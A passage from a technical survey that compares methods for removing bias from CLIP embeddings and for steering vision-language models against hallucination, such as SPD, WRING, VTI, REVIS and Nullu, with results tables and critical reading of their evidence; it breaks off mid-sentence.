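Their most convincing evidence comes from training new linear classifiers on the edited embeddings. After SFID replaced 100 coordinates, these classifiers still predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before the edit. We would expect this if gender lies along directions not aligned with the coordinate axes. If a direction had equal weight in all 512 coordinates, replacing 100 of them would leave about 80% of the difference between the groups along it.

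Zhao and colleagues' own method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), finds the directions with iterative nullspace projection and removes the first r of them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of new linear classifiers when each method targets the attribute in that row.

| Attribute | Guessing at random | Unedited | SFID | SPD, r = 1 | SPD, r = 5 | SPD, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
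| Gender | 50.0 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Race | 14.3 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Age | 11.1 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

Removing five gender directions barely changed accuracy for race and age, but removing ten directions could have large side effects. Removing ten age directions lowered gender accuracy to 55.5%, further than removing ten gender directions did.

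Zhao and colleagues used r = 5 in their other tests, so their edited embeddings still contained linearly decodable gender information. This limit comes from how they searched for directions, since LEACE shows that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to make the averages of two groups equal.

After the removal, SPD puts a constant back. If the rows of U are the removed directions and m is the average embedding of the images for which a random forest is least sure of the attribute, the edited embedding is

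x″ = x − UᵀUx + UᵀUm.

The last term is the same for every embedding and serves much the same purpose as LEACE's correction for the mean. It raised classification accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points in three models and had almost no effect on fairness.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the methods on two tasks. The first was classifying people in FACET into 52 occupations, where they measured fairness by the average gap between two demographic groups. The second was finding the right photograph for a gender-neutral caption in Flickr30K, where they measured fairness by how far the gender balance of the top 100 results deviated from the dataset's. XVLM, like CLIP, compares images with text.

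| Model | Method | Occupation accuracy (%) | Group gap | Right image ranked first (%) | Search skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 51.9 | 11.08 | 57.2 | 0.188 |
| | SFID | 50.9 | 9.63 | 56.9 | 0.141 |
| | SPD | 51.4 | 9.55 | 57.0 | 0.118 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | 52.2 | 11.60 | 58.9 | 0.172 |
| | SFID | 52.1 | 10.15 | 58.5 | 0.074 |
| | SPD | 51.3 | 9.94 | 59.7 | 0.070 |
| XVLM | None | 55.7 | 11.72 | 80.8 | 0.236 |
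| | SFID | 53.7 | 9.91 | 78.0 | 0.203 |
| | SPD | 54.3 | 9.85 | 79.1 | 0.186 |

The paper's formula defines the group gap as the difference in how often the model predicts each occupation for the two groups. Averaged over 52 occupations, that difference can't exceed 3.8 percentage points. The reported values are larger, so they presumably compare people with the same true occupation.

SPD had the smallest group gap and the lowest search skew in all three models, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. But its group gap was only 0.06 to 0.21 smaller than SFID's, while the reported standard deviations were around 0.8 or 0.9. The differences in skew between the two methods were also well within the reported deviations.

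Here too, the information a classifier can decode differs from the information the model uses. SFID left gender almost fully decodable, yet it reduced the bias in both tasks almost as much as SPD did. CLIP only compares its embeddings with a fixed set of captions, and an edit can change those comparisons without removing the gender information.

Zhao and colleagues also applied SPD to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL. For prompts about a person in one of 83 occupations, the more frequent gender appeared in 83.3% of the images before the edit and 78.7% after.

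### How projection can amplify other biases

In *Wring Out the Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias by projection tends to strengthen others that the researcher did not consider. They define the bias of an embedding v towards d₁ over d₂ as cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂). For example, "a loyal dog" might be closer to pictures of labradors than to pictures of pit bulls.

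One cause is renormalisation. Let v have length 1 and a component c along the removed direction u, so that v = cu + r with r at right angles to u. Removal leaves r, whose squared length is 1 − c². Cosine similarity divides by length, so in effect it compares other vectors with

r/√(1 − c²).

For any vector d at right angles to u, the similarity therefore grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). If c = 0.6, the remaining length is 0.8 and the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so removing only the background raises a breed bias of 0.20 to 0.25. The hair-colour caption in Chuang and colleagues' test would lose at least 65% of its squared length, so its factor would be about 1.7 or more.

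This is the mechanism that Gerych and colleagues call bias amplification, although they write the factor as ‖v‖/‖v − Pv‖, where P projects onto the removed subspace. Their full formula also covers concepts that are not at right angles to that subspace. For d₁ and d₂ of length 1 it amounts to

new bias = (old bias − (Pv·d₁ − Pv·d₂)) / ‖v − Pv‖, for ‖v‖ = 1.

The projection eliminates the removed component's contribution to the bias and magnifies the rest. If that component accounted for 0.10 of the 0.20 in the example, the new bias would be 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125, lower than before. So projection always amplifies existing bias along directions unrelated to the removed concept, but it may raise or lower bias along related directions.

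Removing a term from the similarity changes the order of search results because the remaining terms, including other biases, then account for a larger share of the differences between images. Renormalisation does not affect this order, because it multiplies all similarities with a given query by the same number. It can change the result of classification, however, because each caption has its own factor. For example, if a caption embedding has a component of 0.6 along the removed direction, its remaining length is 0.8. Renormalisation then raises a similarity of 0.20 to 0.25, which puts the caption above an unaffected one at 0.22.

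### Rotation instead of removal

The alternative that Gerych and colleagues propose, WRING (short for Weighted Rotational Debiasing), replaces the removed part with a neutral vector of the same length:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w.

Here w is a unit vector in the removed subspace that has the same cosine similarity to every group direction. If the columns of A are the unit-length group directions and **1** is a column of ones, then w is A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1** rescaled to unit length.

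In the example vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.48, 0.64), the first two coordinates stand for "indoors" and "outdoors" and the third for a breed. Projection followed by renormalisation gives (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which raises the breed component from 0.48 to 0.6. WRING gives approximately (0.42, 0.42, 0.48, 0.64). The vector is now equally close to "indoors" and "outdoors", its length is still 1, and its breed component has not changed.

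WRING changes the direction of each embedding's component in the subspace to a neutral one and keeps its exact length, rather than erasing the concept. SPD restores some of the lost length by adding a neutral vector, but it uses the same vector for every input.

Gerych and colleagues tested the method on photographs of people, dogs and clothing. They neutralised one concept, such as race, and measured how the balance of another, such as gender, changed among the top search results. Their main charts show only the absolute size of this change, but the appendix also shows whether bias rose or fell. The table gives the appendix results for directions computed from labelled images, with standard deviations.

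| CLIP model | Targeted bias, unedited | After projection | After WRING | Other bias, projection | Other bias, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% ± 17.4 | +0.4% ± 4.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% ± 20.5 | −1.5% ± 3.4 |
| ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% ± 16.4 | +1.6% ± 2.4 |

Both methods reduced the targeted bias by about the same amount, but projection increased the other bias on average, while WRING hardly changed it. When Gerych and colleagues took the directions from text prompts instead, neither method changed the other bias by more than about 1%, but the targeted bias barely fell in one model and rose in the other two.

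The largest side effects occurred on CelebA. With ViT-B/32 and queries about behaviour, neutralising race changed the gender imbalance by 21 percentage points under projection and by 0.3 under WRING. CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used labels predicted by CLIP.

WRING also had side effects when used to neutralise gender in a hair-colour test on CelebA. The accuracy gap for gender fell from 17.0 to 9.2 points, compared with 11.9 under projection. But the gap for skin tone grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points, compared with 6.4 under projection, and the gap for age grew from 1.6 to 4.1. Keeping similarities to unrelated directions fixed therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for every group.

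### PRISM: learning the projection from generated descriptions

All the methods so far require the researcher to name the bias in advance. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) leaves that step to a large language model. The model receives the class names and lists irrelevant attributes that might be associated with them. For "camel" and "panda", it might list deserts and bamboo. It then writes scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute.

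PRISM learns a matrix P from the embeddings of these descriptions by minimising a loss over pairs of them. A pair with similarity s adds 1 − s to the loss if the two descriptions have the same class but different attributes, and max(0, s − m) if they have different classes but the same attribute. This pulls together descriptions of camels in deserts and camels in forests, and pushes apart descriptions of camels and pandas in the same desert until their similarity falls below the margin m.

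PRISM applies the same learned matrix P to an image embedding x and a caption embedding t, so it compares them by (Px)·(Pt) = x·(PᵀP)t. In effect, it learns a new inner product. The loss doesn't require P to be a projection in the strict sense, where applying P twice gives the same result as applying it once.

A simpler variant, PRISM-mini, does use strict orthogonal projection, removing the embeddings of the attributes that the language model lists. Because (Px)·(Pt) equals x·(Pt) for such a projection, projecting the image embeddings x as well as the caption embeddings t does not change the classification. Apart from any rescaling of the caption embeddings, PRISM-mini is Chuang and colleagues' plain projection with different prompts.

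With CLIP ViT-L/14, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. PRISM-mini reached 69.5% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. With ResNet-50, PRISM scored 70.2% on Waterbirds, lower than the calibrated projection's 74.0%.

The result depends heavily on the language model. On CelebA, PRISM reached 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o, but only 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model, both worse than leaving CLIP unedited. Molahasani and colleagues report that a margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Finding such a value in the same way requires labelled images, which the method is meant to work without.

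PRISM assumes that CLIP's text embeddings contain the same biases as its image embeddings. Molahasani and colleagues checked this by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, close to the 38.3% for photographs. But only one of the two weakest groups was the same for both, so the text and image biases overlap but aren't identical.

### Subspaces for objects and appearance

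Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, used a broader source of directions. Nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance, so they embedded more than 140,000 words from the dictionary database WordNet and looked for a subspace specific to each part of speech. For nouns, they chose k orthogonal directions, the columns of W, to maximise

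‖WᵀX_noun‖² − ‖WᵀX_adjective‖² − ‖WᵀX_verb‖² − ‖WᵀX_adverb‖²,

where each matrix X holds the embeddings of one word class. The solution consists of the k leading eigenvectors of the matrix formed by the same sum and differences of the products XXᵀ. An ordinary SVD of the nouns would find directions in which nouns vary a lot, even if adjectives vary just as much along them. The subtracted terms discourage such directions.

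Oldfield and colleagues also took into account that CLIP embeddings lie on a sphere. They mapped each embedding to the flat space that touches the sphere at the average embedding, removed or kept the subspace there, and mapped the result back. The edited vector has length 1 without rescaling and lies closer to the average. The method reduces the amplification that Gerych and colleagues later described. For an embedding at an angle of one radian from the average, removing a component of 0.6 in the flat space magnifies the other components by about 7%, rather than 25%.

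Deleting the adjective subspace from the text embedding before passing it to an image generator removed visual styles, so a prompt with a painter's name produced pictures of the person instead of imitations of the paintings. This deletion also prevents users from describing appearance with adjectives. Deleting a narrower subspace, built from 830 artists' names, left ordinary adjectives working and still blocked the style of Qi Baishi, who was not among the 830. The evidence for both edits is example images, with no count of how often the edits succeed.

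Keeping only the noun subspace of the image embeddings improved classification on 14 of 15 datasets. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet but fell from 62.5% to 61.0% on a dataset of flowers. The subspace in this test kept 500 of the 512 dimensions, so the gains came from discarding only 12 directions. Oldfield and colleagues note that word classes can't separate two meanings of the same noun, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine.

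## Steering against hallucination by adding a vector: VTI and REVIS

Editing a CLIP embedding changes the similarity scores directly, but in a generative model, an edited hidden state passes through all the remaining layers, and each word the model writes influences the next. A vector meant to discourage invented objects can therefore also change how long an answer is, how much it explains, or whether it makes sense. VTI (2024) adds vectors in every layer for every input, while REVIS (2026) adds one vector in one layer, and only when the hidden state suggests a hallucination.

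### How VTI builds its vectors

*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which adds one set of vectors to the vision encoder and another to the language model.

The visual vectors go back to an observation about noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise to images, most of the encoder's output features stayed stable, but about 15% varied considerably. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, although noise alone tended to increase it. Averaging is slow, because the encoder has to process every copy, and it loses detail. A linear classifier trained on the averaged features reached only about 62% accuracy. VTI tries to imitate the effect of averaging with a vector computed in advance:

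1. Take an image, hide randomly chosen patches in 50 different ways, and run the encoder on every copy.
2. For each layer and position, average the hidden states over the copies and subtract the hidden state for the intact image.
3. Repeat this for 50 images and take the first principal direction of the resulting differences.

For a new image, VTI adds α times this direction to the encoder's hidden states in every layer and at every position. The main text describes hiding "a few patches", but the appendix gives a mask ratio of 0.99. If that is the share of hidden patches, the masked copies show almost none of the image, and the direction doesn't represent a mild disturbance.

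The textual vectors come from pairs of captions. Liu and colleagues took truthful captions for 50 images and used GPT-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 to produce a second version of each with invented objects, chosen partly because they often occur with the real ones. They ran the model on the image with each caption, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and subtracted the hallucinated caption's state from the truthful caption's. VTI multiplies the first principal direction of these differences by β and adds it to the language model's hidden states in every layer.

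The captions in a pair differ in more than truthfulness. In the paper's example pair, the truthful caption has about 130 words and the hallucinated one about 80, and only the hallucinated one calls something "uncertain". The direction may therefore also encode length or level of detail. The description also doesn't specify whether the principal component analysis subtracts the average difference first. If it does, the direction could miss the shift that all pairs share.

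### What VTI improved

Liu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images and measured hallucination with CHAIR. The table also shows the share of the objects in the images that the captions mentioned.

| Vectors added | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Objects found (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| Visual only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| Textual only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
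| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |

Captions became about 8% shorter, but that explains little of the improvement. If each object still had the same independent risk of being wrong, the shorter length would lower CHAIR_S only from 51 to about 48. The captions also mentioned slightly more of the objects actually present. On InstructBLIP, another generative model, CHAIR_S fell from 54.0 to 43.4.

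MMHAL-Bench has 96 questions about attributes, counts, spatial relations and other topics. GPT-4 judged that 62% of LLaVA-1.5's answers contained hallucinations without VTI and 51% with it, a difference of about ten answers.

VTI's benefit is less certain on POPE's yes-or-no questions. Liu and colleagues report that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%. But Yang and colleagues' figures for the same unedited model average 83.9%, and in the later REVIS experiments it scored 85.6% without VTI and 84.9% with it. The edited model scored about the same in both studies that tested VTI, so most of the gain Liu and colleagues report depends on their low score for the unedited model. Differences in how the model picks its tokens may explain why the unedited model's scores vary between studies.

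Liu and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to unstable visual features, and they show that the visual vector makes these features vary less under noise. The textual vector reduced CHAIR_S slightly more, even though it leaves the vision encoder untouched, so a model can evidently hallucinate less without more stable features. They found that with the textual vector, the model attended less to earlier text and more to the image tokens as it generated words, which would fit a greater reliance on the image.

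They describe the vectors as independent of task and dataset, since they used the same 50 examples for all tests. But they varied the strengths, using α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 for captions to keep answer lengths similar, and 0.9 for both in the other tests.

### The cost to general ability

In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran their own implementation of VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 14.0 to 9.0 on captions limited to 64 tokens, but it also lowered the MM-Vet score from 70.18 to 56.38. MM-Vet consists of open-ended questions that require a model to recognise things, read text, recall facts and calculate, and a language model grades the answers.

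The benefit was small compared with this loss. Wu and colleagues used 100 images, and VTI reduced the number of captions containing an invented object by five. When they allowed 512 tokens, VTI raised CHAIR_S from 31 to 35. On MM-Vet, VTI lowered the knowledge score from 58.6 to 39.9 and the text generation score from 59.0 to 37.8, but raised the mathematics score from 72.7 to 76.9.

It is unclear how much of this applies to VTI in general. Wu and colleagues describe the textual vector as a mean difference rather than a principal direction, and they give no steering strength when describing the baseline. On LLaVA-1.5, their version of VTI lowered the MM-Vet score only from 35.9 to 32.9. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller losses for VTI on that model, from 52.8% to 51.5%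 on the science questions of ScienceQA and from 43.4% to 42.3% on ViQuAE, which tests knowledge about named entities.

A constant vector could do this kind of damage by changing when the model stops writing. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) relates VTI's strength to both CHAIR_S and output length, and finds that VTI changes how likely the model is to end its answer rather than continue. Stopping early lowers CHAIR, as shorter captions generally do, but leaves less room for explanation.

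### Separating the image from the language prior

Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call entanglement. They argue that a vector separating truthful from hallucinated states also encodes the language model's tendency to guess from text, so steering more strongly along it amplifies that tendency too. REVIS tries to construct a vector for visual information that excludes this tendency.

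The data are 100 examples from the caption pairs that Yang and colleagues built for Nullu. Each example contains an image, a truthful caption and a hallucinated one. Wu and colleagues feed the model a caption as if the model had written it, and read the hidden state at the marker that ends the caption, both with and without the image.

The raw visual vector is the average change that the image makes when the caption is truthful:

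v_raw = average of h(image, truthful caption) − h(no image, truthful caption).

The second vector represents the language prior, which in this study means guessing without visual evidence:

v_prior = average of h(no image, hallucinated caption) − h(no image, "don't know" reply).

For the "don't know" state, they average over five replies such as "I don't see any image here." They then remove from v_raw its component along v_prior, a step known as Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation:

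v_vis = v_raw − (v_raw·v_prior / ‖v_prior‖²) v_prior.

This is projection removal applied to the steering vector, not to the model's hidden states, so steering leaves the states' existing component along v_prior unchanged. The formula divides by ‖v_prior‖² because v_prior need not have length 1.

### One layer and a risk threshold

VTI steers in all layers. Wu and colleagues found that truthful and hallucinated states overlap in the early layers of most models they examined and separate only later, so they look for one suitable layer near the end. They define the risk of a hidden state h as

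R(h) = −cos(h, v_vis).

The risk is high when the state points away from the visual vector. To choose the layer, they ask the model yes-or-no questions about the objects in 100 further images and record its hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then move backwards from the last layer and stop at the first one where incorrect answers have a higher average risk than correct ones. However, their detailed algorithm includes a line that instead selects the layer with the largest difference, which may be a different layer.

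The threshold τ comes from the same questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it is the 80th percentile of the risk among correct answers. Before each new token, the program computes the current risk in the chosen layer and adds αv_vis to the state only if the risk exceeds τ, with α = 1.6 for this model.

The edit is very sensitive to layer. In LLaVA-1.5, steering in the chosen layer gave a CHAIR_S of 30.0 and an MM-Vet score of 33.5. Steering one layer later gave a CHAIR_S of 51.0 and an MM-Vet score of 12.3, and nearly half of all mentioned objects were hallucinated.

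### Results of REVIS

The next table compares the methods on captions of up to 512 tokens. MME is a set of yes-or-no questions on perception and reasoning. Higher scores are better on both MM-Vet and MME.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 31.0 | 8.1 | 70.2 | 2,328 |
| | VTI | 35.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 2,084 |
| | REVIS | 25.0 | 8.2 | 72.2 | 2,345 |
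| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 54.0 | 15.8 | 35.9 | 1,754 |
| | VTI | 35.0 | 15.6 | 32.9 | 1,507 |
| | REVIS | 30.0 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 1,787 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | None | 30.0 | 7.5 | 47.0 | 1,804 |
| | VTI | 29.0 | 6.1 | 43.4 | 1,685 |
| | REVIS | 26.0 | 6.3 | 47.5 | 1,817 |

REVIS avoided the large losses of VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, it lost almost as much on MM-Vet as VTI did, but did much better on MME. REVIS also lowered CHAIR_S on four other models, by 2 to 7 points. It takes about 0.025 seconds per token, about the same as the unedited model, while visual contrastive decoding takes about twice that.

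The abstract reports a reduction in hallucination of about 19% relative to the best competing methods. But that figure is the drop in CHAIR_S from 31 for the unedited Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 25 with REVIS. The best competitor reached 29. With 100 images, each point is one caption, and the score moves by several points for no apparent reason. At strengths of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, CHAIR_S was 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29. The main results use a strength of 1.6, which had the lowest score. CHAIR_I didn't improve on this model.

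REVIS raised average POPE accuracy from 88.2% to 90.0%, but it also made the model answer "yes" more often when asked about absent objects, which is somewhat unexpected for a method against hallucination. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so the rate of false "yes" answers can be calculated from the accuracy and the rate of correct "yes" answers. In the adversarial setting, REVIS raised correct "yes" answers from 79.9% to 86.4% of the questions about present objects, and false ones from 5.7% to 10.8% of the questions about absent objects. Both rates also rose in the other two settings and on LLaVA-1.5, where false "yes" answers in the adversarial setting went from 11.8% to 16.2%.

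A vector that represents "there is visual evidence" might have this effect because it would make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This tendency apparently did less harm in captioning, where the prompt doesn't suggest an object to the model.

### Collapse and a CHAIR score of zero

Wu and colleagues also steered with v_raw, without removing the language prior. This worked better than VTI at strengths below 0.4, but performance dropped quickly above 0.5. At about 0.7, the model stopped producing usable text and CHAIR fell to zero.

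A score of zero is easy to reach, because CHAIR only counts mentions of absent objects. An empty answer scores zero, and so does one harmless word repeated endlessly. Wu and colleagues show failures that add no hallucinated objects to the count. In one, LLaVA-1.5 starts to describe a ribbon-cutting ceremony and then writes "until" over and over. In another, strong steering reduces the whole description of a girl playing tennis to a file name, "image.jpg".

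Yes-or-no tests can miss the same failure. LLaVA-1.5 repeated "until" when Wu and colleagues applied the orthogonalised vector without the risk threshold. The captions were worthless, but POPE accuracy was 86.5%, almost the same as with the threshold (86.7%), because the model needs only one sensible word to answer a POPE question. The MM-Vet score fell from 33.5 to 28.8. Papers that claim to reduce hallucination should therefore also report the length of the captions, the share of real objects they mention, and a score on open-ended questions.

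Yin and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method. As they increased the steering strength, POPE results for the older Qwen-VL model first improved and then dropped steeply. Steering in more parts of the model had the same effect. Large shifts presumably push hidden states outside the range that later layers normally receive.

### Does making two vectors orthogonal separate two concepts?

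After orthogonalisation, adding v_vis does not change the component along v_prior in that layer. This separates visual information from guessing only if the two vectors represent those concepts, and both also contain other things.

Averaging v_raw over 100 images removes most of what is specific to any one of them and leaves what they share, including the fact that the input contains an image. Wu and colleagues suggest that the file name "image.jpg" may reveal a general signal for images. v_prior compares a long, detailed description with a short refusal, which differ in length, style and topic as well as in guessing. A vector orthogonal to v_prior is therefore orthogonal to this mixture, not necessarily to guessing itself, and other directions may also encourage guessing.

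The procedure also treats the two vectors unequally. If v_raw = (1, 1) and v_prior = (1, 0), orthogonalisation assigns the shared first coordinate entirely to the prior and leaves (0, 1) for the image. If visual information does use the first coordinate, the method discards part of that information. Removing v_raw from v_prior instead would keep the visual vector intact and leave (0.5, −0.5) for the prior, and there is no purely geometric reason to prefer either option.

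Wu and colleagues say the consistent results across models confirm that orthogonality between visual evidence and language priors is a "fundamental property" of such models. But the correction can make any two non-parallel vectors orthogonal, and it would have been unnecessary if these two already were.

Their best evidence for the correction is that v_vis tolerates much greater strengths than v_raw. Here, the length of the vectors matters. If c is the cosine between v_raw and v_prior, then

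‖v_vis‖ = ‖v_raw‖ √(1 − c²).

Wu and colleagues call the cosine high in deep layers but don't give a value, and their equations don't rescale v_vis afterwards. If the cosine were 0.95, v_vis would be only 31% as long as v_raw. A strength of 1.6 would then move the state as far as v_raw does at 0.5, where the raw vector still worked reasonably well. If the cosine were 0.5, a strength of 1.6 would be equivalent to almost 1.4 for v_raw, and the greater stability would have to come from the direction. Comparing the two vectors at equal length would show whether the direction makes v_vis more stable. LLaVA-1.5's collapse without the threshold shows that an orthogonal vector can also break a model.

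The comparison with VTI doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality either, because REVIS also steers one layer instead of all of them, leaves the vision encoder unchanged, and acts only above a threshold. The threshold clearly matters on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, but removing it makes almost no difference on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Choosing the vector to fit the question

VTI and REVIS use the same vectors for every question. Yin and colleagues doubted that this is adequate. They sorted questions from two datasets into four clusters by meaning and found that the difference between truthful and hallucinated answers varied from cluster to cluster. The experiments on "two" and "three" suggest a similar problem, since a direction fitted on one type of picture often failed on another.

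Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering stores one truthfulness vector for each cluster of questions. To compute the vectors, the method runs the model on each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. It records the difference in activations at the attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between positions, and averages these differences within each cluster. For a new question, it compares the text with the average question of every cluster and uses the vector of the most similar cluster. It adds this vector only in the attention heads where the differences are largest.

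A second vector, the same for all questions, is meant to strengthen perception. Yin and colleagues obtain it by comparing an intact image paired with a correct list of its objects to a noisy image paired with a list of objects that aren't in it. Image quality and the accuracy of the text change together, so this vector doesn't represent perception alone.

On LLaVA-1.5, the full method lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0 to 30.8, compared with 35.8 for VTI. Removing the perception vector raised the score to 34.2, and removing the truthfulness vectors raised it to 42.4. Merging the truthfulness vectors into one fixed vector gave smaller gains on MME and made Qwen-VL worse on position questions than it was without steering. This supports choosing the truthfulness vector by question, although the test that found four clusters best, out of two to five, also used MME.

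Unlike VTI, the method improved accuracy on general questions, from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA and from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE with LLaVA-1.5. Gains this large outside hallucination tests suggest that the vectors affect more than the tendency to invent objects. They may, for example, help the model pick one of the offered answers, since Yin and colleagues fitted them partly on multiple-choice questions.

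### Directions from sparse autoencoders

All the vectors so far come from pairs of conditions that a researcher sets up. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large collection of directions from hidden states without being told which concepts to look for. Its encoder converts a hidden state x into a list of feature values zⱼ, typically 10 to 100 times as many as x has entries, of which only a few are active at a time. Its decoder rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of directions dⱼ, up to a constant:

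x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values. Ideally, each direction represents one concept that a person can recognise, and a researcher can steer with it.

*Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (Hua, He and colleagues) and *SAVE* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) apply this to hallucination. *SAVE* asks the model whether certain objects are present to find the features that best indicate that it is processing visual information. Its published code can add the directions of features linked to correct answers, subtract those linked to hallucinations, or do both. *Dr. No* (2026) uses features associated with abstaining and with committing to an answer to make a model decline questions that the image can't answer, which is difficult to do without losing correct answers to other questions.

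*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) spells out the arithmetic of such an edit. The study selects the 50 features that are most clearly more active for images that contradict the model's expectations, and the 50 that are most clearly less active. It raises the former by α_v and lowers the latter by α_p. An autoencoder reconstructs hidden states imperfectly, so replacing a state with the decoder's output would lose information. The edit therefore adds only the change in that output to the original state. If the decoder is linear, as in the formula above, this change is

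α_v Σ_visual dⱼ − α_p Σ_prior dⱼ,

which doesn't depend on the state. The edit amounts to adding a fixed vector, as VTI does. What the autoencoder contributes is a different way of finding it.

Autoencoders can also help restrict an edit to part of an image. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the connector of a LLaVA-style model so that an autoencoder fitted on text alone could reconstruct the image tokens. They could then, for example, subtract the direction for "dog" from the tokens that show the dog, or add the direction for "cat". They report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them over the best methods that steer the vision encoder. For such local edits to work, each token must represent its own part of the image. With the smallest language model they tested, the token that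 most strongly activated an object's feature lay on the object in 93% of cases when the vision encoder was DINOv2, but in only 20% when it was CLIP's.

Researchers disagree about whether autoencoders provide better directions than mean differences. Kravets and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoder directions better preserved the rest of a scene. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection in language models, a plain instruction in the prompt steered two Gemma 2 models better than any edit of hidden states, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Mean differences were among the best methods for detecting a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, later traced part of the problem to the choice of features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on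 the output, and discarding them made steering two to three times as effective.

VTI, REVIS and Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering compare their results with other decoding or steering methods, but not with a prompt that asks the model to name only what it can see. They therefore don't show how much of their improvement such a prompt could achieve.

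## Removing a hallucination subspace: Nullu and its successors

VTI and REVIS steer by adding vectors, whereas Nullu edits the model's weights once to remove a subspace. The same edit applies to every image, even when the model would not have made a mistake, and may remove useful information along with the error. Later methods try to limit this damage by adapting the edit to each input.

### How Nullu finds its subspace

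Nullu starts from images that each have a truthful description and a second one into which GPT-3.5 has inserted invented objects, much like the caption pairs behind VTI. For each layer it edits, the method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image with each description and record the hidden states.
2. Average the states over the tokens, which gives one vector per description.
3. Subtract the truthful vector from the hallucinated one and stack the differences of all pairs into a matrix.
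4. Apply an SVD without subtracting the average difference, and keep the first k directions as the columns of a matrix V.
5. Replace the weights W of the layer's MLP with (I − VVᵀ)W. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

Yang and colleagues edit the upper 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. They justify the procedure with a simple model of the hidden states. In this model, the state for a truthful description consists of truthful content and noise. The state for a hallucinated description has the same content, plus a hallucinated component and different noise. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the shared content, and the leading directions of the difference span the hallucinated component.

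As with VTI's captions, however, any consistent difference in style or length between the two descriptions also affects the result. Averaging over tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of length. For example, suppose the average includes the image tokens, whose hidden states are the same in both runs because they come before the text. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens would account for 576 of 676 states with a 100-token description, but 576 of 636 with a 60-token description. The average for the longer description would therefore be closer to the average text state, by about 5% of the distance between the average image and text states. This shift would occur even if both descriptions were true.

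### Input or output of the MLP

The formula (I − VVᵀ)W can mean two different edits, depending on whether a state x is written as a row or a column. Yang and colleagues use rows when they explain how Nullu works, so the layer computes xW. The edited layer computes x(I − VVᵀ)W, which removes the hallucination subspace from the MLP's input. In a later comparison with preference training, they use columns, so the layer computes Wx and the edited layer computes (I − VVᵀ)Wx, which removes the subspace from the MLP's output.

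The dimensions of the edited matrix would show whether the program projects the matrix's input or its output. The directions in V have as many entries as a hidden state, and an MLP expands the state to more entries before reducing it to the original number. The program can therefore project the input of the matrices that expand the state or the output of the matrix that reduces it. With either edit, the unedited attention units can still use the component already in the hidden state.

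The comparison with preference training makes more sense if the projection acts on the input. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Yang and colleagues simplify the model to a single matrix W that turns a state into scores for the next word. They show that the first step of DPO changes W partly by terms of the form

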